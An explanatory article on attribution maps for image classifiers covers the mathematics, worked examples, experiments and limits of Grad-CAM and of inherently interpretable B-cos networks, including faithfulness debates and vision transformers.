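# Grad-CAM and B-cos attribution maps, and how they are used to select image regions

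## What an attribution map is and what it is asked to show

An attribution map gives each location in an image a score for how much it counted towards one output of a neural network. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap over the image. Many papers also call it a saliency map, but Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, uses "saliency map" only for maps without negative scores and "attribution map" for maps in which a location can also count against the output. Grad-CAM computes an attribution map for an already trained network. B-cos networks are designed so that the map follows from their own computation.

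People want an attribution map because a correct answer does not show which cue produced it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier. The car's body is a reliable cue anywhere, but if most cars in the training photographs are on a highway, the highway also predicts the label, and nothing in ordinary training stops the network from using it. If the network relies on the highway, its accuracy stays high on similar test images but can collapse on others. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a well-known case in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

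### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a grid of pixels, often 224 × 224, with three colour values per pixel. In a convolutional network, each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At every position, a filter computes a number, called an activation, that is higher when the local pattern matches the filter. The grid of activations from one filter is a feature map, and it forms one channel of the layer. Feature maps in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, while those in late layers tend to respond to parts of objects.

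The filter moves across the image in order, so the top left of a feature map corresponds to the top left of the picture. The match is only approximate, because the network's later layers use smaller grids. In VGG, a standard image classifier, the last convolutional layer produces maps of 14 × 14 cells (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016, *Grad-CAM*), so each cell stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image. A cell's value also depends on pixels outside its block, since every layer widens the area that feeds a cell. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that maps on a 14 × 14 grid located the signing hand but were too coarse to show the boundaries of individual fingers.

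The last layers turn the feature maps into one score per class, called a logit, with no location attached. Some networks average each feature map over all its cells and take a weighted sum of the averages; others feed every cell into fully connected layers, which mix all positions together. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods usually explain the score because, as Grabska-Barwińska notes, the probability barely moves when the network is nearly certain, and the gradient these methods depend on shrinks towards zero. The probability of "cat" can also rise merely because the score for "dog" has fallen. Each map explains one class score, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has a map for each animal.

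### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient of a class score gives, for each input value, the rate at which the score changes when that value changes very slightly and all others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all these rates. It can also compute them for the cells of a feature map instead of the pixels, and Grad-CAM starts from these feature-map gradients.

A rate of change is not yet a share of the result. Take a model with two inputs,

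f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 1,

and an image in which x₁ = 0.1 (a dark pixel) and x₂ = 0.9 (a bright one). The gradient is (5, 1). By that measure the dark pixel matters five times as much, and a small change to it would indeed move the output five times as far. The output itself is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, and the bright pixel supplied almost two thirds of it. The weight w measures sensitivity and the product w × x measures contribution, and here they rank the two pixels in opposite order.

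The method called input times gradient multiplies each input by its gradient. For a colour image, the products for red, green and blue are commonly added to give one signed score per pixel. In a linear model without a constant term, these scores sum exactly to the class score, a property known as completeness. Grabska-Barwińska trained such a model on handwritten digits. In an image of a 3, nearly all the digit's pixels contributed positively to the score for "3", and in an image of a 6, most pixels contributed negatively to the score for "1". Because of the multiplication, a pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero however large its weight.

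Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call the two notions local and global importance, and prove that in general no map can satisfy both for a piecewise-linear network. Their argument starts from the fact that a linear model of D inputs has D weights and a constant, D + 1 numbers in all, while a map has only D. Wang and colleagues point out that completeness gives a single equation with as many unknowns as there are inputs, so infinitely many maps satisfy it. Each method therefore has to make a further assumption about what "counted towards" means, and methods differ in which one they make.

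### What bias terms leave out

The constant in a linear model is called its bias term. If the example had a bias of 2, so that f = 5x₁ + x₂ + 2, the output would be 3.4, but the two pixels' contributions would still sum to 1.4. The remaining 2 is the bias, which can't be attributed to any pixel.

In a single linear model this is harmless, since the constant is the same for every image. A deep network has a bias at nearly every neuron, and between its layers it usually has ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. For any given image, such a network behaves like a linear model, f(x) = w(x)·x + b(x), but both w(x) and b(x) depend on which units the image activates. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the problem with a function of one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the curve is flat, which researchers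 call saturation. The gradient there is zero, so input times gradient gives the only input no credit for an output of 1.

The leftover term can be large in practice. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network using only its bias term correctly classified more than 30% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a data set with a hundred classes. Grabska-Barwińska ran a photograph of a gazelle through ResNet-50, a common classifier, and got a class score of 18.3. The products of activation and gradient, summed layer by layer, were far from that score, and at many layers the sum was negative.

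Without biases the discrepancy disappears. If a ReLU network has none, doubling every pixel value doubles the class score, and more generally f(kx) = k f(x) for any positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k, at k = 1, gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ,

so input times gradient accounts for the whole score. When Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases from ResNet-50 and retrained it, the sums at every layer agreed with the new score of 20.2, and the network recovered more than 99% of its original performance. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, likewise describe the loss of accuracy from dropping biases as surprisingly minor in the two application areas they tried. The retraining matters, though. Most of the modern classifiers that Grabska-Barwińska surveyed stopped working when their biases were simply set to zero.

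A complete map is not necessarily a better one. In Grabska-Barwińska's tests, the signed maps from the bias-free ResNet-50 were more accurate, but the best saliency maps obtainable from the network did not improve, and the paper concludes that completeness "is not essential for interpretability". That seems right for a viewer who wants to know roughly where to look. It seems less so for anyone who wants to add up scores and report them as shares of the total, because the scores must then account for that total.

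### Faithfulness and plausibility

People judge attribution maps by eye, but a map can look convincing for the wrong reason. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing whose terms also apply to images, distinguishes plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to humans) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model did). An explanation can have either quality without the other. According to the paper, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

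*Noise or Signal* (2020) sorts photographs by what a classifier needs in order to get them right. One group requires the background. The network classifies these photographs correctly when given either the full image or the background alone, but incorrectly when the object is placed on a different, randomly chosen background. If an attribution map for one of these photographs neatly outlined the object, most viewers would approve of it, even though it would not show that the classifier's answer depended on the background.

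*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) measured how well Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the outline of the object and, by adding noise to the images, how sensitive each network was to the foreground. Average overlap was similar across networks, but sensitivity differed widely. Good overlap with the object is therefore weak evidence that the network depended on the object. The result does not show that any single map is wrong, since both figures are averages and response to noise is only one way of measuring dependence.

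Attribution maps are commonly judged by how much they overlap with regions that people mark as important. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes several methods that score plausibility this way, by counting the important pixels that fall inside a region drawn by a person. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) tested human attention maps as explanations of image classifiers and found them less faithful than Grad-CAM-type maps. The regions people attend to are evidently a poor guide to the regions a network relies on.

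A map can also look wrong and be right, as in a toy experiment from Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). These lecture notes were written largely by an AI model, so the experiment is better as illustration than as evidence. It adds a small white square to the corner of every training photograph of a car and trains a network to tell cars from cats. The network scores 98% when the square is present at test time and 63% when it is absent. On photographs with the square, the Grad-CAM map always peaks there. A viewer who expected the map to highlight the car would think it was broken, but it correctly shows that the network relies on the square.

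### Three views of when to trust a map

On one view, a map computed after training is good enough if it passes checks. Post-hoc methods of this kind explain a network without changing it, so nobody has to retrain it or accept lower accuracy, an advantage that Selvaraju and colleagues stress for Grad-CAM. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* reports two checks of Grad-CAM maps. Deleting pixels in the order of their Grad-CAM scores lowered the probability of the predicted sign about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random, and randomizing the weights in the last part of the network made the maps lose their focus on the hand.

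Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, prefer to build the explanation into the network's architecture. Their B-cos networks have no biases, and for each image the whole computation reduces to one set of weights applied to the input. The product of weight and input is therefore an inherent explanation. They warn that efforts to make post-hoc maps look better may make them less faithful.

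Others would trust a region, whichever method selected it, only after a test showed that changing it changes the output. But an image with parts removed is unlike the images the network was trained on, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell whether the score fell because evidence was removed or because the image was unfamiliar. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, that the metrics researchers use to evaluate maps can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent with one another.

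These positions overlap more than their advocates sometimes suggest. Researchers can run a deletion test on a B-cos map, as on any other map, and a post-hoc map that passes one at least partly meets the demand for intervention. The advocates disagree about whether exact agreement with the network's arithmetic is enough to make a map trustworthy, and whether passing a test on a few hundred images is enough to justify trusting the map for the next one.

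### From a map to regions

A map of a 224 × 224 image holds 50,176 scores. Someone who wants to know which parts of the image mattered, or a program that will process only those parts, needs a short list of regions instead. Another reason to work with groups of pixels is that the importance of a group may not follow from the importance of its individual pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that a bicycle remains recognisable when any single pixel is missing, but much less so when a whole wheel is missing.

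The usual method for selecting regions starts with one score per pixel. It divides the image into patches, commonly squares on a regular grid, and combines the scores inside each patch into one score. It then adds patches in order, highest score first, until it reaches a cut-off, such as when the chosen patches hold a set share τ of the total positive score. Grad-CAM is unusual because its scores start on a grid about as coarse as the patches, and they look like pixel scores only after the map is enlarged to the size of the image.

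## Grad-CAM: a map computed after training

Grad-CAM generalizes the earlier method of class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks with one particular kind of final layers. In those networks, the class score is exactly the sum of one contribution from each cell of the last feature maps, and CAM displays these contributions. Grad-CAM applies the same procedure to networks with more complicated final layers, where its map only approximates each cell's contribution.

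### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that compute the class score as a weighted sum of feature-map averages, an ending known as global average pooling. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of feature map k in row i and column j, wₖ for the weight of that map for the chosen class, Z for the number of cells and b for the bias. The score is

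y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) + b.

The order of the two sums does not matter, so the same score is also

y = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) + b, where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j).

The class activation map, M, has one value per cell. It is the sum of the feature maps, each weighted by how much its pattern counts for the class. The average of M over all cells is the class score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues set that bias to zero, which they say has little to no effect on accuracy, so the average of their map equals the whole score. M divides the score among the cells of the last feature maps, not among pixels, and the activations in those cells already include the effects of earlier layers' biases.

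The weights differ by class, so each class has its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

Many classifiers of the time, including VGG and AlexNet, ended in fully connected layers instead, where no single weight connects a feature map to a class. To use CAM on these networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, then retrained the networks on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes. VGG's error rate, the share of images whose highest-scoring class was wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, though adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. The map also describes the retrained network rather than the classifier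 someone wanted to explain.

### The steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues avoid the retraining by computing the channel weights from gradients. For one image and one class, the procedure is as follows.

1. **Forward pass.** Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer, along with the class score y. The feature maps record which patterns the network detected and where.
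2. **Gradients.** Compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map, Gₖ(i, j) = ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j). The backward pass starts with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class, so the gradients concern only the chosen score. It stops at the last convolutional layer and never reaches the pixels.
3. **Spatial average.** Average each channel's gradient over its cells to get one weight per channel, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Gₖ(i, j). A positive weight means that more of this pattern would, on average, raise the score.
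4. **Weighted sum.** Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results. A cell gets a high value when patterns that favour the class are strongly active there.
5. **ReLU.** Set negative values to zero, which leaves only the cells that count in favour of the class.
6. **Upsampling.** Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels by blending neighbouring cells. For display, software also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

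Steps 3 to 5 fit into one formula:

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ ).

Selvaraju and colleagues call the weights a "partial linearization" of the network after the chosen layer. In effect, Grad-CAM treats that part of the network as a weighted sum with one weight per channel. This is a strong simplification. A pattern may help the class in one place and hurt it in another, and averaging over the channel can then highlight cells that the network did not use.

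### A worked example

Suppose the last layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. Written row by row, the feature maps are A1 = [[4, 0], [2, 2]] and A2 = [[0, 3], [1, 0]], and the gradients of the class score are G1 = [[1, 1], [3, −1]] and G2 = [[−1, 1], [−2, −2]].

The four gradients in G1 add up to 4, so the first channel's weight is 4/4 = 1. Those in G2 add up to −4, which gives the second channel a weight of −1. The weighted sum is therefore A1 − A2.

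| Cell | A1 | A2 | G1 | G2 | A1 − A2 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The sum is [[4, −3], [1, 2]], and the final map is [[4, 0], [1, 2]]. The top left cell scores highest because the first channel is strongly active there and the second is inactive. Only the second channel is active at the top right, and its weight is negative, so the cell gets −3, which ReLU sets to 0. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell would cover 112 × 112 pixels, and enlarging the map would smooth its edges without adding information.

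### Why negative values are dropped

Selvaraju and colleagues say they use ReLU to keep the regions that support the class, because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog's face is likely to lower the score for "cat". Without ReLU, the share of ImageNet images on which their method failed to name and box the object correctly rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

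That test mainly rewards a map for outlining the object, though. In the same set of experiments, using the absolute values of the gradients slightly improved the result, to 58.19%, even though this ignores whether a channel counts for or against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues note that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test can't fully capture whether a map distinguishes between classes. The experiment therefore supports using ReLU to find objects, but it doesn't show that the negative values were wrong.

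Reversing the sign of all the gradients before step 3 recovers the discarded part. The resulting map highlights the cells that count against the class, and in the worked example it is [[0, 3], [0, 0]]. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing the content of those regions should make the network more confident of the class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the counterfactual map for one animal should highlight the other.

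### When Grad-CAM and CAM agree

In a network that ends in global average pooling, the two methods give the same map up to a constant factor. The score of such a network depends on each cell only through the channel's average, so a small increase in any cell of channel k raises the score by wₖ/Z times that increase. The gradient Gₖ(i, j) is wₖ/Z everywhere. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, and αₖ is also wₖ/Z. Before ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore

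Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) = M(i, j)/Z.

The average of M is the class score minus the bias, so these values sum to y − b. Rescaling the map for display removes the factor 1/Z.

For example, if the feature maps of the worked example feed a pooling network with weights 4 and −4, the averages of A1 and A2 are 2 and 1, so the score without its bias is 4 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 4. Every gradient is now 4/4 = 1 in the first channel and −4/4 = −1 in the second. The weighted sum is again [[4, −3], [1, 2]], and its cells add up to the score of 4. The CAM map is [[16, −12], [4, 8]], which is four times the weighted sum in every cell.

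After ReLU, the cells no longer add up to the score without its bias, because their sum is 7 and that score is 4. A statement such as "this cell holds 57% of the importance" would then give the cell's share of the positive total. The sum need not match the score even before ReLU outside pooling networks, because the gradients differ from cell to cell and averaging them removes those differences.

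### The case for the method

Grad-CAM's main advantage is still that it doesn't change the network or its accuracy. It also takes little compute, because it needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass to produce the map. A method that covers up parts of the image and records how the score changes needs a new forward pass for each part, so covering 196 patches one at a time takes 196 passes.

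The output can be any number that the network computes from the feature maps by differentiable steps, not only a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues used the log probability of a sentence from a captioning network. For a caption that mentioned a pizza and a man, the map highlighted both but not the woman nearby. They also tested a network that answers questions about pictures. When the question was about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap. pytorch_grad_cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace 🤗 Image Classification Models*, a guide to a software library for such maps, describes the quantity to be explained as a function that the user supplies, and lists ready-made functions for classification, segmentation and object detection.

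The hydrant example also shows that the map depends on the chosen class, which Selvaraju and colleagues treat as a basic requirement. They compare Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation. This method sends gradients back to the pixels but, at each ReLU, lets through only positive gradients at units with positive activations. Guided Backpropagation shows fine detail, but its maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph are almost identical. Grad-CAM's maps for the two animals highlight different places because changing the class changes the channel weights.

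The most practical argument for Grad-CAM is a case in which its maps helped researchers fix a biased classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images per class from an image search engine. The network did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the training images turned out to be men, while 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the classes the same size, accuracy on the balanced set rose to 90%, and the new maps highlighted features such as white coats and stethoscopes. This improvement is better evidence of the maps' value than the maps alone, since it came from acting on them. Counting the men and women in the training images might also have revealed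 the problem, but someone would have had to suspect it first.

Selvaraju and colleagues also added faint noise to a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the animals, even though the network gave both classes a probability of practically zero. The researchers present this as robustness, which it is for someone searching for the animals, but it also shows that a clear map for a class does not mean the network predicted that class. Rescaling the map for display makes this easier to overlook, because it gives weak and strong maps the same maximum. The values before rescaling carry some information. In another test, the researchers used a cut-off on the map's highest value to reject classes that were not in the picture.

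### Guided Grad-CAM and the human studies

A Grad-CAM map can locate a cat but can't show which details made the network choose "tiger cat" over other cats. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. The product, called Guided Grad-CAM, shows details from Guided Backpropagation, such as the cat's stripes, in the region Grad-CAM locates. These details are hardly specific to the class, since Guided Backpropagation draws nearly the same lines for every class. Randomization tests also raise doubt about how much these details depend on training.

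The distinction matters for reading the original human studies, because both tested combined maps of this kind. Neither showed people a plain Grad-CAM heatmap.

In the first study, the researchers took photographs containing exactly two kinds of object from PASCAL VOC 2007, a data set of everyday scenes. They made maps for one object at a time, using VGG and AlexNet. They then asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, which of the two objects each map depicted. The study used four kinds of map for each of 90 pairs of image and category, and each map received nine answers. The workers chose correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Deconvolution, a similar pixel-level method, scored 53.33% by itself and improved when multiplied by the Grad-CAM map.

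Selvaraju and colleagues asked workers to choose between the two objects in the photograph, so guessing would be right about half the time. Workers who saw the Guided Backpropagation maps did no better than that. The gain of almost 17 points is evidence that Grad-CAM adds information about the class, but workers who saw the combined map beat guessing by only about 11 points.

In the second study, which was about trust, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and VGG for the same image and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG). VGG is more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 on PASCAL against AlexNet's 69.20. Selvaraju and colleagues used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so that the predictions would not reveal this difference. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.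 People could evidently pick the better network from its maps, but they could mostly do so without Grad-CAM, which added 0.27 on a scale spanning four points.

A third comparison with people did use plain Grad-CAM. For 1,374 pairs of image and question, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps of a question-answering network with maps of where humans had looked to find the answer. The rank correlation was 0.136, on a scale where 1 means that two maps put all locations in the same order and values near 0 mean that their orders are unrelated. This is above chance but small. Like other comparisons with human attention, it also provides little evidence about faithfulness.

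### The comparison with occlusion

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues measured the rank correlation between five kinds of attribution map and occlusion maps, averaged over 2,510 PASCAL images. To make an occlusion map, they slid a mask across the image and recorded how much the class score changed at each position.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
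| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

c-MWP is another method that passes a signal backwards through the network, splitting it among units by a probabilistic rule. In this test, plain Grad-CAM did almost as well as the combined version, Guided Grad-CAM, so the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM added very little.

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their maps are more faithful than those of all existing methods. The ranking supports this only for the five methods compared. Even for Grad-CAM, a correlation of about 0.25 is low enough that the Grad-CAM and occlusion maps can differ considerably on which regions matter. Occlusion may cause part of the disagreement, because it shows the network unfamiliar images and its results depend on the size of the mask. The researchers tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a good compromise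 for their example image. Even if occlusion is partly responsible, someone who takes a high Grad-CAM score to mean that hiding a patch would lower the network's class score will often be wrong about individual patches.

### Which layer, and how coarse

The formula works for any convolutional layer, and using the last one is a compromise. It is the last layer that still preserves position, and its channels are the most useful for separating one class from another. When Selvaraju and colleagues moved to earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG, the maps for "tiger cat" located the cat less and less well. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps stayed good throughout the final group of layers, which share one grid size, and failed in earlier groups with finer grids. These judgements rest on a handful of pictures, but they have a plausible explanation. An early channel may respond to any vertical edge, and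 because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, it can't weight the edges on the cat more heavily than those on the fence behind it.

The price of the last layer is a coarse grid. VGG's 14 × 14 map has only 196 values, and many newer networks end with a 7 × 7 grid, which leaves 49 values and blocks of 32 × 32 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Selvaraju and colleagues show the consequence in an experiment that used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects. Bicycles were missed, probably because their frames are too thin for a 14 × 14 grid. (In a picture of two people, the outline covered only the faces, but there the cause was more likely that the network relied on faces than that the grid was coarse.)

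Zhou and colleagues got a finer grid for CAM by removing the last few layers of GoogLeNet, another classifier. This took its maps from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 cells but again required retraining. With Grad-CAM, a user can get a finer map by picking an earlier layer of the unchanged network, but the map will separate the classes less well.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its main layers process these tokens instead of convolutional feature maps. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. Their final layer computes the class scores from this token alone.

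The tokens keep the order of their patches, so software can lay them out as a grid. An example in pytorch_grad_cam has 145 tokens of 384 numbers each. The code discards the class token and arranges the other 144 in 12 rows of 12. The first number of every token forms the first feature map, the second number forms the second, and so on, which gives 384 feature maps of 12 × 12 cells. The code rearranges the gradients in the same way, and the rest of Grad-CAM is unchanged.

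Choosing the layer takes more care than in a convolutional network. After the last attention step, the patch tokens can no longer influence the class token, so the gradient of the class score with respect to them is zero. All the channel weights are then zero and the map is blank. The user has to take the tokens from before that step, and the guide's code for the standard vision transformer uses the output of the second-to-last layer. Transformers such as Swin don't have this problem because they have no class token and instead average their final tokens, which is the kind of ending CAM was designed for.

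Even with a suitable layer, it is less clear what a cell of the map represents. Attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, so by the late layers a token may hold much that did not come from its own patch. Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, cite work which found that some tokens store information about the whole image and often dominate attribution maps. They also object that Grad-CAM uses only one late layer, although a transformer computes its answer over many. Cheng et al. (2025) attribute the difficulty to the classifier using only the class token, which means that training does not directly constrain the other tokens in the last layer. They show an example in which Grad-CAM misses the objects.

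Ali and colleagues measured a faithfulness correlation on five image collections, where a perfect explanation would score 1. Grad-CAM scored between 0 and 0.03. Their own method did better on all five, but its scores ranged only from about 0.03 to 0.16, so the results are clearer evidence that the methods differ than that any of them is good. Both papers were also introducing a rival to Grad-CAM, and such comparisons depend heavily on which layer the researchers took the tokens from.

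## B-cos networks: a map built into the network

Grad-CAM replaces the last part of a finished network with a simplified weighted sum. A B-cos network doesn't need this replacement because, for any one image, its whole computation from pixel values to class score already equals a weighted sum. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) achieved this in *B-cos Networks* by changing the operation that each neuron performs. This change also causes training to push the weights in the sum to resemble the patterns that identify a class.

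### The B-cos transformation

An ordinary neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. If x is the vector of inputs and w the vector of weights, the result is

wᵀx = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. An ordinary neuron can therefore produce a large output because the input matches its weights, or merely because one of the vectors is long.

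The B-cos transformation fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1), with ŵ = w/‖w‖.

The designer chooses B, which is at least 1 and usually 2. With B = 1, the extra factor disappears and the neuron is linear. Because ŵᵀx already contains one cosine, the output has magnitude ‖x‖ · |cos(x, ŵ)|^B and the same sign as the cosine.

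A cosine is never larger than 1, so a B-cos unit's output can't exceed ‖x‖, the length of the input, and equals it only when the weights point in exactly the same direction as the input. The unit can therefore raise its output only by turning its weights towards the input, whereas an ordinary neuron can also do so by making its weights larger.

A larger B suppresses inputs that match the weights poorly. When the angle between the input and the weights is 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5, so the output is half its maximum with B = 1, a quarter with B = 2 and an eighth with B = 3. At 10 degrees, the output with B = 3 is still about 96% of the maximum.

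The transformation also keeps the form of a linear map. Grouping the extra factor with the weights gives

B-cos(x; w) = w(x)ᵀx, with w(x) = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) ŵ,

which is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, call this dynamic linearity. A function has the property if f(x) = W(x)x, where W(x) depends only on the input and the function's parameters.

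Dynamic linearity is a weak property by itself, because any function with a single output f(x) satisfies it for every nonzero x if W(x) is set to f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖². That choice divides the output among the inputs in proportion to their squares, regardless of what the function does internally. The B-cos weights are more informative because they are the network's own trained weights, scaled down where they align poorly with the input. ReLU networks without biases are also dynamically linear, but Groß and colleagues point out that the weights of these networks generally can't be interpreted in terms of alignment in this way.

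### From layers to a contribution map

All the units in a layer receive the same input, a. If their scaled weight vectors form the rows of a matrix W̃(a), the layer's output is W̃(a)a. This output is the input to the next layer, so a network with L layers computes

f(x) = W̃_L(a_L) ⋯ W̃₂(a₂) W̃₁(x) x = W(x)x.

For a given image, every factor is an ordinary matrix of numbers, and together they multiply into one matrix, W(x). It has one row per class, and each row has one weight for every input value. If w_c(x) is the row for class c, the contribution map for that class is

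s_c(x) = w_c(x) ⊙ x,

where ⊙ means multiplication element by element. As with input times gradient, adding the products for the colour channels gives one signed score per pixel. These scores add up to the class score, so the map is complete. Unlike Grad-CAM, the method has no ReLU step at the end, and evidence against the class stays in the map.

Stopping the product at an earlier layer gives a map for a unit inside the network. Böhle and colleagues used such maps in a B-cos version of the classifier DenseNet-121 to find features that responded to bicycle wheels, red beaks, and faces with headgear.

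### A two-layer example

Suppose B = 2 and the input is x = (3, 4), which has length 5. Two units, A and B, receive this input, and a third unit, C, receives their outputs.

| Unit | Weights | Weighted sum | Cosine | Output | Scaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | (0.6, 0) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.08 | 0.956 | 4.86 | (0.574, 0.765) |

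Unit B's weights point in exactly the direction of the input, so its output is the maximum, 5. Unit A's weights point in a different direction, so its output falls from 3 to 1.8. The input to unit C is therefore (1.8, 5), whose length is about 5.31. Its weighted sum is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.08, and multiplying by the cosine, 5.08 / 5.31, gives about 4.86.

To trace this output back to x, multiply the scaled weights:

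W(x) = 0.574 × (0.6, 0) + 0.765 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.803, 0.612).

The contributions are 0.803 × 3 ≈ 2.41 and 0.612 × 4 ≈ 2.45, which add up to 4.86. The first input has the larger weight, but the second contributes slightly more because its value is higher.

### Why training aligns the weights

The output of a B-cos unit cannot exceed the length of its input vector, so the output of a plain B-cos network also has an upper limit. The network reaches this limit only if every unit's weights are aligned with its input. Training the network to score the correct class highly therefore moves the weights towards alignment with images of that class.

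Böhle and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy because it rewards high scores directly. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A sigmoid function turns each class score into a probability, and the loss falls as the probability approaches 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With softmax, only the differences between scores matter, so a network can also reduce the loss by lowering the scores of the wrong classes. Under binary cross-entropy, the weights have to align with patterns that are specific to the class, because aligning with something that appears in every image, such as plain sky, raises the wrong scores as well.

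A toy experiment in the same paper shows the effect of B. A single unit had to separate a cluster of points from other points in two tasks, with the cluster unchanged and the other points in different places. With B = 1, the best weights differed greatly between the tasks because they described the boundary between the groups. With a high B, the best weights were the same in both tasks and pointed at the cluster, making them a kind of prototype for the class, which is easier to recognise than a boundary.

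To encourage positive evidence, the researchers add a fixed constant, log(1/(C − 1)), to every class score before the sigmoid, where C is the number of classes. A score of zero then gives a probability of 1/C. With a thousand classes, the constant is about −6.9, so an absent class's score can stay near zero while the correct class needs a high score. Because the constant is the same for every class, it doesn't change which class scores highest.

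In one B-cos ResNet-18, the maps highlighted the edges of every image instead of the object. The network had learned to use the edges to raise the scores of all classes and the object's features to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The contribution maps were correct but hard to read. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible again. The researchers preferred to change the training targets for wrong classes from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes. This makes zero the ideal score for wrong classes, and the new maps focused on the object. Readable maps evidently depend on the training objective as well as the architecture.

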